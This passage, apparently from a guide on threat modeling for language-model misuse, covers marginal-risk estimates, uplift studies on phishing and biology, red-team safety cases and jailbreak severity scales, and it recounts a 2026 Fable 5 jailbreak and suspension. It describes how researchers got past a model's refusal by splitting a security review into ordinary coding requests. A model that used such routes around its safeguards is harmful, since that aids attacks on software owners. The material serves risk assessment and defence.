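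Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that intervening at the model level sometimes makes sense, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. The disagreement is narrower than the titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor also say that training models to refuse is not useless. The text of a request often doesn't reveal the victim, so the team writing the goal statement has to specify who the victim is.

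### Harmless answers that add up

A person can also do harm by combining several harmless answers for a purpose they never state. Someone planning something dangerous will usually need a good deal of ordinary help, and may ask questions that a student or an office worker could also ask. No single answer breaches a restriction, and a reviewer who read any one of them would probably approve it.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most questions a would-be bioweapons attacker would ask concern synthetic biology in general, so a model that was certain never to help would have to refuse all help with bioengineering. They also argued in 2024 that information on how to create pathogens was readily available online, and that the hard parts were the laboratory work and spreading the weapon. That judgment may become outdated as models improve, but their first argument doesn't depend on it.

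How much of a user's activity the goal statement has to cover depends on the goal. A team can usually tell from one conversation whether a user got past a restriction, but a harmful project may extend over weeks, and the evidence for it may lie only in the overall pattern. Narayanan and Kapoor note that an analyst who reviews an account with hundreds of queries has much more information than a model that judges each query by itself. An attack can also reveal what the earlier questions were for, but too late to protect the victims.

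### One goal in three forms

The man's goal could appear in a threat model in any of these forms:

| Form | Goal statement | The attacker succeeds when | Task it suits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restriction | A user deliberately gets past the technical restrictions on threatening messages | The model produces text that its owner has restricted | Classifying incidents and cataloguing techniques |
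| Guardrail | A user finds an input that makes the model write a threat its developer trained it to refuse | One such input works | Testing, comparing and repairing safeguards |
| Harm | A user gets the model's help to frighten someone who has cut off contact with him, whether or not a restriction stands in the way | That person is afraid | Deciding whom to protect, what to restrict and what to fix first |

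The restriction form helps people sort incidents consistently. A reviewer can compare an output with a written list of restrictions, and two companies can exchange reports of a technique without first agreeing on how much harm it does. The guardrail form is better for engineers, who can run the same automated test on two versions of a model and see which version's guardrails fail less often.

The harm form is the hardest to test because the woman's fear occurs later and elsewhere, and the developer may never hear about it. It can also become too broad, since almost any email could contribute to some harm, and "a user gets help with something harmful" is too vague for an engineer to act on. The statement needs to specify a kind of victim, a kind of harm and what the model contributes. But it is the only form that mentions the woman, and the only one that covers the note about her new flat.

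The threat model should also state what the attacker wants separately from what happens to the victim, because the two can differ. The man wants the woman to be afraid, but a fraudster wants money and may not care how his victim feels. Some attackers barely have a purpose. Qi and colleagues observe that casual users sometimes push a system into bad behaviour out of curiosity or for amusement, and give Microsoft's 2016 chatbot, Tay, as an example. If the threat model listed only "to have fun" as the goal, a reviewer might dismiss the threat and forget the people who had to read the results.

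A team can use all three forms, but it should write the harm form first and derive the restrictions and tests from it. It can then check the lists against each other. If no restriction addresses a particular harm, the team may have found a gap, or a case like the friendly note, where no reasonable restriction on the model would help and the protection has to come from somewhere else. If a restriction doesn't correspond to any harm, as with the travel firm's rule about staying on topic, the firm may still want to keep it, but it should queue off-topic outputs such as limericks separately from threats.

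## Estimating the harm a model adds for people outside the system

A developer can see its own losses in its accounts, but it seldom hears about losses to people outside the system. If a fraudster uses a chatbot to write messages that trick a pensioner out of her savings, she may tell her bank, the police or nobody.

A developer that learns a fraudster used its model to take a woman's savings still doesn't know how much harm the model added. Fraudsters took people's savings long before language models existed, and this one might have succeeded with a script copied from a website. To find out, the developer has to estimate the harm with the model available and subtract the estimated harm without it. Researchers call the difference marginal risk. They use "uplift" more narrowly, for how much more an attacker can do with the model than with the other means available.

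### Two invented cases

A simple estimate of the difference over a year is

added harm = number of attackers × (chance of success with the model − chance without it) × harm per success.

Here it is for two threats, with invented numbers:

| | Fraud | Weapon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attackers per year | 10,000 | 100 |
| Chance of success without the model | 2% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Chance of success with the model | 2.6% | 3 in 100,000 |
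| Harm per success | $5,000 | $10 billion |
| Extra successes per year | 60 | 0.002 |
| **Added harm per year** | **$300,000** | **$20 million** |

The fraudsters would succeed 200 times a year without the model and 260 times with it. With the model, their victims would lose $1.3 million a year, but only $300,000 of that would be due to the model. A developer that counted the full $1.3 million would include frauds that would have happened anyway, and one that counted only its own losses would record zero.

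In the weapon case, the model adds one successful attack every 500 years on average. The $20 million in the table is a yearly average. In almost every year the model adds no harm, and in a very rare one it adds $10 billion.

The $20 million estimate also depends heavily on the added chance of success, listed in the table as 2 in 100,000. The estimate would be zero if the model didn't help at all, and $200 million if it helped ten times as much as assumed.

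The fraud estimate also has a wide range, from zero to $3 million, but an experiment could narrow it. With common statistical settings (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), distinguishing a rate of 2.6% from 2% takes about 10,000 attempts in each group, which is feasible with emails. Distinguishing 3 in 100,000 from 1 in 100,000 would take nearly 800,000 attempts to build a weapon in each group.

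The formula assumes that the model changes only the chance of success. A model that makes fraud cheaper may also attract new fraudsters. If the number of fraudsters doubled to 20,000, victims would lose $2.6 million with the model and $1 million without it. The added harm would be $1.6 million, more than five times the first estimate. When the number of attackers or the harm per success might also change, it is safer to calculate the total harm with and without the model and subtract.

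Harm can be measured in units other than dollars. For the man who wants to frighten his former partner, the unit could be the number of people frightened.

### The marginal risk framework

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned this kind of comparison into a method. They asked how much open models, whose weights anyone can download, add to the risk of misuse beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. The idea had appeared slightly earlier in a policy brief led by Bommasani, and *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises both the brief and Kapoor and colleagues' framework.

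The framework has six steps, which Kapoor and colleagues based on threat modeling in computer security. One of their worked cases is the use of image generators to make sexual pictures of real people without consent:

1. **Identify the threat.** The attackers are individuals or online groups who make pictures of people they know or of public figures.
2. **Describe the existing risk.** People had long done this with Photoshop, and users of one Telegram bot had made over 100,000 sexualised images of women.
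3. **Describe the existing defences.** Social media platforms can limit the spread of the pictures, and a nonprofit coordinates their removal across platforms.
4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** Users can adapt an open model to one specific person, and non-experts find the result much easier to use than Photoshop. There had already been several real incidents.
5. **Ask how easily society can defend against the added risk.** Many of these models run on a phone or laptop, so recalling them isn't feasible, but action against the specially adapted versions and against distribution is.
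6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** Kapoor and colleagues expect people to go on misusing the models already released, even if future ones have strong safeguards.

They conclude that open models add considerable risk here, although the risk was already high. For automated searches for software vulnerabilities, they conclude that open models do not add considerable risk, partly because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the same models. That conclusion applies to the models of early 2024 and shouldn't be assumed to hold for later ones.

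Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. Those six didn't show by themselves that open models had increased the risk, though that doesn't make them wrong. For example, a researcher who gets a model to give accurate information about dangerous pathogens has shown what the model can do, but the added risk could be small if the same information is on the web.

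The formula compresses the framework, which doesn't itself require any multiplication. In the formula, the existing risks and defences determine the chance of success without the model, and the evidence of added risk determines how far that chance rises with it. This compression makes it easy to drop the framework's fifth step. A defence that didn't exist when the team made its estimate, such as a better fraud check at the victim's bank, can lower the chance of success both with and without the model.

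### Phishing emails at a German university

Phishing is one of the few kinds of misuse for which researchers can measure something close to both chances. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent test emails to 7,741 university employees as part of their regular security training and counted how many clicked the link. For most of those with public information online, a chain of freely available models extracted details from web pages, then wrote a profile and a personalized email. About 10.0% of these employees clicked.

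| Comparison | Click rate | Difference with the model's personalised emails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generic email written by a person | 4.1% | 5.9 points higher |
| Generic email written by a model | 3.7% | 6.3 points higher |
| Personalised email written by an expert | 24.2% | 14.2 points lower |

The uplift from the same set of emails is therefore either large or negative, and the right comparison depends on what attackers would have done otherwise, which is largely a question of labour. The expert, a senior researcher, needed nearly 12 hours to write 100 emails. The models produced 4,010 for about $120, or $0.03 each. At a 10% click rate, those would bring in about 400 clicks, and the expert would need roughly 190 hours to get as many. A criminal with one valuable target may still do better by hand, but one who wants to reach thousands of people would probably have sent a generic email,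 so its 4.1% click rate is the fairer baseline.

The study may somewhat overstate the advantage over generic emails. Most of the generic emails went to employees with no public information, who may differ from the rest, and click rates for generic emails were as high as 7.6% in some of the smaller comparison groups. But the university had warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming, and the models were weaker than the best commercial ones, so Czybik and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

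The more serious limitation for estimating harm is that the study counted clicks. To estimate a figure like the $5,000 in the fraud case, a team would also need to know how many of the people who click then give up a password or money, and how much they lose.

The estimate of added harm also depends on the baseline in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026). In this experiment with 101 people, 12% of the control group clicked, compared with 54% of those who received emails from human experts and 54% of those who received fully automated ones. The model raised the click rate by 42 percentage points over the control emails, but did not raise it over the experts' emails.

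In longer frauds, a model may do better than the people it replaces. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, studied romance-baiting, in which a scammer builds a relationship with the victim over weeks before steering them into a fake investment. For a week, 22 participants exchanged messages with a human operator and a model, believing both were human. They complied with 46% of the model's requests and 18% of the human operators'. The study was small and, again, measured compliance rather than lost money.

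Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked inside scam organisations. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them survivors of human trafficking who had worked under threats of violence. If models take over the messaging, the targets may lose more money while the gangs force fewer people to work for them. An estimate based only on the targets' losses omits the harm to workers, both with and without the models.

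### A laboratory trial with novices

Researchers can't run 800,000 trial attempts at a weapon, so they divide the attack into stages and study those. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses the same product of attack frequency, chance of success and harm. It calculates the chance of success by multiplying the chances of passing each stage, given that the attacker has passed all the earlier ones.

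For example, five stages with a 10% chance each give the 1 in 100,000 in the weapon case. Raising one stage to 30% or all five to about 12.5% gives 3 in 100,000. A developer that looks only for a dramatic improvement at one stage would overlook a model that helps a little at every stage. The multiplication can also make an attack look harder than it is if an attacker has several ways past a stage. Two independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 19% chance of getting past it.

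In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether models help with laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI tools, and 77 to use the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models were the leading ones of mid-2025 and ran without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous content. All participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions. The assessors didn't know which participants had used a model.

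The main measure, fixed in advance, was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with model access completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real effect, so this result doesn't prove that the models didn't help. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

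Hong and colleagues' other results suggest a modest benefit. The group with models had higher success rates on four of the five tasks and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In an analysis added after the trial, they pooled the tasks and estimated that a model makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models could therefore have lowered the chance of success or more than doubled it. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

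A ratio like this isn't an estimate of harm, because the formula uses the difference between the chances of success with and without the model. If, for illustration, the estimate of 1.42 applied to the whole attack in the weapon case, the chance of success would rise from 1 to 1.42 in 100,000, adding $4.2 million a year in expected harm. The ends of the interval give a reduction of $2.6 million and an increase of $16.2 million. If the chance without the model were ten times higher, these dollar figures would also be ten times larger. The trial provides no information about that chance.

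There are good reasons not to use these figures for a real model. The participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did separate tasks rather than one continuous project. It is also unclear whether small gains multiply from stage to stage. If they did, a gain of 1.42 times at each of five stages would come to almost six times, but the pooled estimate for the three core tasks together was only 1.32, again with a wide interval.

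Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable worst-case estimate for frontier models, or for models with more tools built around them. Users may also become more skilled. In the trial, 40% of the participants with access to models never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. A team assessing a later model could reuse the trial's design but would need new results.

### From red-team hours to expected harm

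Hong and colleagues tested models without their classifiers, but a developer usually releases a model with safeguards and needs to know how much harm remains. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a hypothetical developer could estimate the remaining harm. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the risk from a system stays below a stated threshold. The paper considers novice attackers who have less than $30,000 and spend more than two weeks attempting to cause large-scale harm.

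The developer's experts first write a set of requests that represents the help such a novice would want. A red team paid to get past the safeguards then tries to get useful answers to these requests, and the developer records how many each member succeeds with and how long it takes. The red teamers keep their accounts so that the test can continue, but real users who kept trying would be banned, so the developer adds the time it would take to get around a ban, which it estimates in a separate test.

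The developer then enters these times into an uplift model. For a situation s, such as "no assistant" or "assistant with safeguards", the expected damage per year is

R(s) = a × D × ∫ p_s(t) f(t) dt.

Here a is the expected number of attempts, D is the damage per success, p_s(t) is the chance of success for someone who works for time t, and f(t) describes how long different attackers are willing to work. The integral is the average chance of success over all attackers, so this is the same product as before. The added harm is R with the safeguarded assistant minus R with no assistant. (In the printed equation for "no assistant", the success curve is the one for the assistant without safeguards. This looks like a slip, since Clymer and colleagues define a separate curve for that case.)

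The safeguards reduce the harm by using up the attacker's time, even though a persistent attacker can still get every answer. In the weapon case, suppose an assistant without safeguards gives an attacker a 3 in 100,000 chance of success after 30 days, and that getting past the safeguards takes another 60. An attacker must then work for 90 days to reach the same chance. If only ten of the 100 attackers are willing to do that, and the rest fall back on other means, the added harm drops from $20 million to $2 million.

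The time a jailbreak takes is more informative here than its success rate, which researchers usually report. If an attack works 5% of the time, a determined person might try it twenty times, so the developer needs to know how long twenty attempts take.

The red team continues its work after release. If its results indicate that the risk will pass the threshold, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues simulated a jailbreak that defeats every safeguard becoming available. The risk took three months to pass the threshold because the attackers still needed time to carry out their projects. They describe the one-month limit as arbitrary, and the three-month figure depends on their example parameters.

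This approach works only for slow harms. The man who wants to frighten his former partner needs only one message, and she might read it the same evening, so a correction within a month would come too late to help her. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their safety case is hard to make when a few requests can do significant harm, and they leave fast-moving threats as an open problem.

The other weakness is that the red team's work supplies only some of the inputs. The number of attempts and the damage per success come from expert judgment, and if the experts are wrong about the damage by a factor of ten, so is the final estimate. The model also assumes a fixed number of attempts, so it leaves out anyone who tries only because the assistant exists. Clymer and colleagues call it a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" but argue that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than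 none.

### A baseline that moves

All of these estimates depend on what "without the model" means. A developer could compare its new model with a world that has no language models, or with the models that people can already use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers use various baselines, and cites a warning by Alaga and Chen (2025) about a "boiling frog" effect, in which the total risk keeps rising without anyone detecting it.

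Suppose that each new release raises the weapon attackers' chance of success by a fifth over the best model before it. The first release adds $2 million a year, and none of the later ones looks much worse than its predecessor. After ten releases, the chance is about six times what it was at the start, and the harm added since then is about $52 million a year. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could lead to exponential growth in risk. It says the concern is greatest for open models, because a developer can withdraw a closed model but can't recall weights that people have downloaded.

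It recommends that developers not compare a model only with other models. Adding a fixed baseline, such as the internet without language models, would reveal the gradual increase. But a fixed baseline becomes harder to observe as models spread. Hong and colleagues had to block AI tools on their participants' devices and network, and four of the 76 people in the internet group still reported using them occasionally.

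Comparing a model with existing ones still helps in deciding whether holding back a particular release would protect anyone. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) takes this view, describing the added risk as minimal if an open model only replicates what is already cheap and accessible elsewhere. It also cautions that a comparison at release doesn't settle how much harm may follow, because people can later modify an open model and weaken its protections.

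This baseline creates a further problem when several developers use it. If two of them release equally capable models in the same week, each can truthfully report that its own model adds nothing, because attackers could use the other one. The $20 million then appears in neither threat model. A developer can avoid this by reporting two figures, one measured against the models already available and one against a fixed, dated baseline.

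### Disasters too rare to count

A critic could also object that an estimate for a rare disaster is little more than a guess. Experience won't correct it quickly. With the numbers in the weapon case, the chance of no successful attack in ten years is about 99% without the model and 97% with it. Even if the model helped ten times as much as assumed, that chance would still be 81%, so a decade without an attack would be very little evidence of safety.

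Estimating the stages separately helps because researchers can observe people attempting some of them, as Hong and colleagues did. It doesn't help with the other two factors, the number of attacks and the harm from each. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* gives no values for these factors for biological attacks, so it doesn't calculate expected casualties. That seems wiser than publishing a precise figure based on guesses.

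A safeguard that halves the added chance of success also halves the added harm, as long as it doesn't change the number of attackers or the harm per success. A team can therefore compare two safeguards against the same threat without agreeing on how many attackers there are or how bad an attack would be. It does need absolute figures to compare the weapon with the fraud. In that comparison it should give the whole range, from zero to $200 million, because a reader who sees only "$20 million" may mistake it for a measurement.

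An estimated range doesn't cover threats that nobody has thought of. Kapoor and colleagues list these "unknown unknowns" among the limits of their framework, which also doesn't weigh a model's risks against its benefits.

### Small additions that pass unnoticed

A team can also overlook harm by dividing it into many small pieces. For example, a developer might review only threats that add more than $100,000 of harm a year. Suppose its model raises the success rate of 50 kinds of fraud by a tenth of a percentage point each. If each kind has 10,000 attackers a year and each success costs the victim $5,000, each kind adds $50,000 of harm a year. The developer would review none of them, although together they would cost the public $2.5 million a year.

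Clymer and colleagues set their threshold for a whole class of risks, but their safety case examines one pathway to harm in detail and relies on experts to rule out the others. If the experts compare each remaining pathway with the threshold separately, several could each fall below it even though their combined harm exceeds it. Adding up the harm from all the pathways before comparing the total with the threshold would avoid this.

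Adding the rows is easy when they are all frauds measured in dollars. It is harder when one row is $50,000 of stolen savings and another is forty people afraid to go home, because someone first has to decide how to weigh the fear against the money.

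## Scoring and handling a reported jailbreak

A developer can spend months estimating how much harm its model adds, but when someone reports a jailbreak, the developer may have to decide that same afternoon whether to pull engineers off other work. Security teams usually make this decision with the help of a severity score, a number or level used to prioritize reports.

Suppose a researcher with an ordinary account finds a prompt that makes a chatbot write threats to any person the user names, and reports it to the developer. Under the most widely used scoring scheme, this report scores 0 or 5.3 out of 10, depending on one judgement by the reviewer. Neither score reflects how many people might receive the threats or how frightened they might be.

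### Two scores from CVSS

FIRST, an international association of security response teams, maintains the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) for rating flaws in software. The version 4.0 specification, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), has four groups of metrics. The Base group describes the flaw itself, and the Threat group describes what changes over time, such as whether attackers already exploit it. The Environmental group describes the circumstances of a particular organisation that uses the software. The Supplemental group holds information that doesn't alter the score. If a reviewer fills in only the Base group, the calculation uses worst-case values for the Threat and Environmental groups, according to the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023).

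Some Base metrics describe how hard the attack is. The rest describe the damage to the vulnerable system, which contains the flaw, and to subsequent systems, which are any others that the attack damages, such as a database behind a compromised web server. For each of these two categories, the reviewer rates the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability as none, low or high.

The threat-writing jailbreak is an easy attack because it works over the internet, needs only an ordinary account, and doesn't depend on anyone else's mistake. But a strict reviewer would rate all six types of damage "none", because nobody has read secret data, altered a record or interrupted the service. CVSS then gives a score of 0, however easy the attack is.

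Another reviewer might follow Qi and colleagues and treat the guardrail as a property of the system. Its failure then counts as a low loss of integrity in the vulnerable system, and the score becomes 5.3. Other judgements about the same report change the number again:

| Reviewer's judgement | CVSS 4.0 score |
| --- | --- |
| The jailbreak has no effect on any system | 0 (None) |
| The guardrail's failure is a low loss of integrity | 5.3 (Medium) |
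| As in the row above, but the chatbot needs no account | 6.9 (Medium) |
| The guardrail's failure is a low loss of integrity, an account is needed, and the attacker had to evade a built-in defence | 2.3 (Low) |

A reviewer could defend any of these scores for some chatbot. But every score in the table would stay the same if the prompt produced rude limericks or instructions for a nerve agent instead of threats.

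CVSS 4.0 can account for injuries to people. A reviewer can rate a subsequent system's loss of integrity or availability as "Safety" if the loss could seriously injure someone, for example if an attacker alters the dose from a hospital's infusion pump. *CVSS v4 Equivalence Set EQ4*, from CERT/CC, a vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, shows that this value ranks above "High". Using it would raise the 5.3 score to about 8.

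It is hard to justify applying the value to the threats. The woman who receives one isn't a system, and her phone worked as intended when it delivered the message. Her fear may also fall short of the serious injury that the value requires. The value also belongs to the Environmental group, which is meant for the organisation that uses the software. A hospital can fill it in because it knows which pumps keep patients alive, but the woman doesn't use the chatbot and so has no environment to describe.

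CVSS was not designed to rate harmful text, and security specialists disagree about how much to rely on it even for software. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, recounts that the US cybersecurity agency CISA replaced repair deadlines based on CVSS with a decision method, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization. The complaint was that a severity score doesn't show whether attackers are exploiting a flaw or can reach the affected machine.

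### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In mid-2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published an early draft of a scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It had worked on the draft with partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that gives selected organisations access to its strongest models for defensive security work. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has four axes:

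- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools and information already available. The top score goes to output at the level of a domain expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
- **Breadth** is the number of distinct targets, tasks or attack types for which the technique works. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
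- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public prompt gets the full score. One that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets 0.

The reviewer adds the four scores to find a level, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is 0, the reviewer records CJS-0 without scoring the other axes.

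This scoring is fairly close to estimating added harm as a product. Adding scores on an exponential scale is like multiplying the quantities behind them, and the rule about zero works like multiplying by zero. Capability gain corresponds to the extra chance of success the model gives an attacker, while discoverability and ease of weaponization affect how many people could attempt an attack. Harm per success has no axis of its own, but it enters through the wording of the top score for capability gain and through the judgement that follows the calculation.

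A reviewer can use that judgement to raise the calculated level but not to lower it. Anthropic gives several reasons for raising it, such as a jailbreak having no near-term fix or becoming much worse in combination with other known problems. A narrow, unreliable technique could also receive a higher level if it revealed a critical, hard-to-find flaw in software that many organisations use. This rule prevents a developer from lowering the level of an embarrassing result at the last step, but it offers less protection if the same developer also chose the four scores.

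Anthropic illustrates the capability axis with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software, disclosed in December 2021. In two of its hypothetical cases, a jailbroken model finds the flaw that month, when no other tool could, and these cases receive higher levels. In another, a present-day model finds the same flaw, but every scanner now detects it, so the capability gain is 0 and the finding is CJS-0.

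*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports two more of the examples. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4, and a simple database attack like those in common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

The subtraction in the Log4Shell example correctly measures what the jailbreak adds, but an attacker can still use the flaw to harm an organisation that never repaired its software. Because the baseline includes other language models, the subtraction also has the "boiling frog" problem that Alaga and Chen warned about. A reviewer could therefore record a second capability gain, measured against a baseline from a fixed date.

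The threat-writing jailbreak falls outside the scale, which covers only cyberattacks. A team that borrowed the axes would probably give it a capability gain of 0, since anyone can write a threat. That score is reasonable for the man who wants to frighten one former partner, but it is too low for someone who wants to send ten thousand different threats to the staff of an election office, because the model then provides labour, as it did in the phishing study by Czybik and colleagues. A team that adapts the scale to abuse should count quantity as well as expertise.

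Anthropic invited criticism of the draft and doesn't appear to have published a revised version since.

### The CNAS axes

A few days before Anthropic outlined its scale, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, had proposed another set of axes for the US government to use. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) recommends judging a jailbreak by its universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. They overlap with Anthropic's axes, but not completely:

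| CNAS axis | What it covers | Nearest axis on Anthropic's scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Universality | Whether the jailbreak works for one prompt, many prompts in one domain, or several domains | Breadth |
| Depth | Whether it works for one exchange, a longer conversation, or an agent carrying out a long task | None |
| Unlocks | How dangerous the content is, and whether people could get it elsewhere | Capability gain |
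| Diffusion | How many people can obtain or reproduce the technique | Discoverability, and partly ease of weaponization |

Depth is a useful addition because a jailbreak that lasts for one reply may be of little use to someone who needs an agent to work for hours. An agent is a model that can take actions, such as running programs, over many steps. CNAS cites Anthropic's report on its model Claude Fable 5. The UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak of that model for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Under the CNAS scheme, the extended jailbreak is worse even if both versions produce the same kind of content.

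The unlocks axis also comes closer to measuring harm to victims, since it covers how dangerous the content is as well as whether it is new to the attacker. A reviewer scoring the threat-writing prompt would have to consider how the threats could harm someone. But CNAS gives no points, weights or rule for combining the axes, so two agencies could agree on all four descriptions of a jailbreak and still disagree about whether it needs urgent repair.

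*JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) describes a scoring scheme from 0DIN, a bounty programme for flaws in AI models. Its modules measure how much prohibited content a model produces, from 0 to 100, in areas such as illicit drugs and biological threats, and feed into an overall score from 0 to 10. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* also counts how many models and vendors a technique affects, which is sensible because an attacker can still use the others after one developer repairs its own model. But the scheme measures the amount of prohibited content without a baseline for what is already available, so it can give a high score to information that anyone could find in a library.

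None of these schemes requires a reviewer to write down who could be hurt. Resilient Cyber makes a related complaint about context, since the same technique poses a different risk in a customer service chatbot than in a model that can operate a company's live computers. A team can add the missing information to any score in a short sentence, such as "could frighten a named person; one message is enough".

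### The suspension of Fable 5

The lack of an agreed scale became a practical problem in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model that can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards against that use.

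Researchers at Amazon then got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite those safeguards. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to the security specialist Katie Moussouris, whom Willison (2026) quotes, the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. She says Fable 5 refused a direct request for a security review, so the researchers asked for ordinary programming help instead and turned the results into test scripts through several manual steps.

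The report reached US officials. On 12 June the Commerce Department issued an export control directive that barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model, wherever they were. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality on the spot, so it switched both models off for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the directive as the first known use of export control powers of this kind.

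Anthropic complied with the directive and objected to it the same day. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company said that the government's letter gave no specific details of the concern, and that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It described the flaws it had seen in a demonstration as minor and already known, and said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop essentially all new releases of leading models.

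The administration took the report much more seriously. CNAS says officials described the source as a "highly credible trusted partner", and that the directive came after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable the model. The severity was still in dispute when CNAS wrote on 26 June. That day, the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to some US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July.

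By then Anthropic had tested the finding on other models. It says many less capable models identified the same flaws, and all eight models it tested, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. It had also trained a new classifier. It says this classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless requests. In a statement quoted by Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

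If Anthropic's tests are right, the finding should score at or near 0 for capability gain. The evidence is reasonably good, since Moussouris, who doesn't work for Anthropic, had seen parts of the report and also thought the reaction excessive. But Anthropic outlined its scale only after the suspension, and it had already based its defence on capability gain, the axis that can end the scoring at zero. That is a good reason for someone else to do the scoring, though it doesn't make the scale wrong.

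The public record contains less about the government's reasoning. Officials may have worried more about what the same technique would reveal in other code than about the flaws in the report. If so, the disagreement is about how broadly the technique works, and a test on the reported flaws alone can't settle it.

The two sides also argued far more about the model's capabilities than about possible victims. The victims of a cyber jailbreak would be whoever runs the flawed software. If the flaws in the Amazon report were already public or planted for the test, it is hard to name anyone those results put in new danger. But Fable 5's users did lose access to the model for nearly three weeks.

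### What the bounty programmes accept

A company that runs a bug bounty pays outsiders who report flaws, and its rules determine which reports its staff will read.

Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* separate jailbreaks from other attacks by where the damage occurs. They accept reports of a hidden prompt injection that changes a victim's account. They exclude using a product to generate harmful or false content "in your own session", and give jailbreaks as the example. The victim is normally someone who uses a Google product. If someone uses a jailbreak to generate a threat in their own session, a report of the method doesn't qualify because no Google account was affected.

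The programme covers some harm to outsiders. For example, it accepts a technique for flooding a business's Google Maps listing with fake reviews, which could hurt a business owner who has never used Google's tools. But that harm passes through something that Google runs and displays. The rules also exclude harmful uses that are already possible with other tools, much as these uses score 0 on Anthropic's scale.

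Google published its exclusion of jailbreaks from its bug bounties in 2023 and kept it in a newer programme for AI products. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the largest reward is for attacks that change a victim's account or data in a leading product. Google says a reward programme isn't the right format for problems with content. It wants bounties to bring in reports of security flaws and abuse issues, and asks people to report harmful content in the product itself, where the report can include the model and the context.

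It makes some sense to handle complaints about content separately from security reports. A security engineer can repair a faulty permission check and close the report, while a complaint about content may need a policy decision and retraining. A large number of screenshots showing rude answers could also cause staff to miss the report of a stolen account. But neither reason explains why a technique that reliably produces weapons instructions should be reported through the same button as a rude answer.

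Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that works across a wide range of prompts. The jailbreak must extract detailed answers to a set of harmful biology questions, which Anthropic shows only to accepted participants. Anthropic grades the answers against an internal rubric at its sole discretion.

Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may say that the programme exists and that they take part in it. They need express permission to reveal any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has fixed, or details of the questions, classifiers or models.

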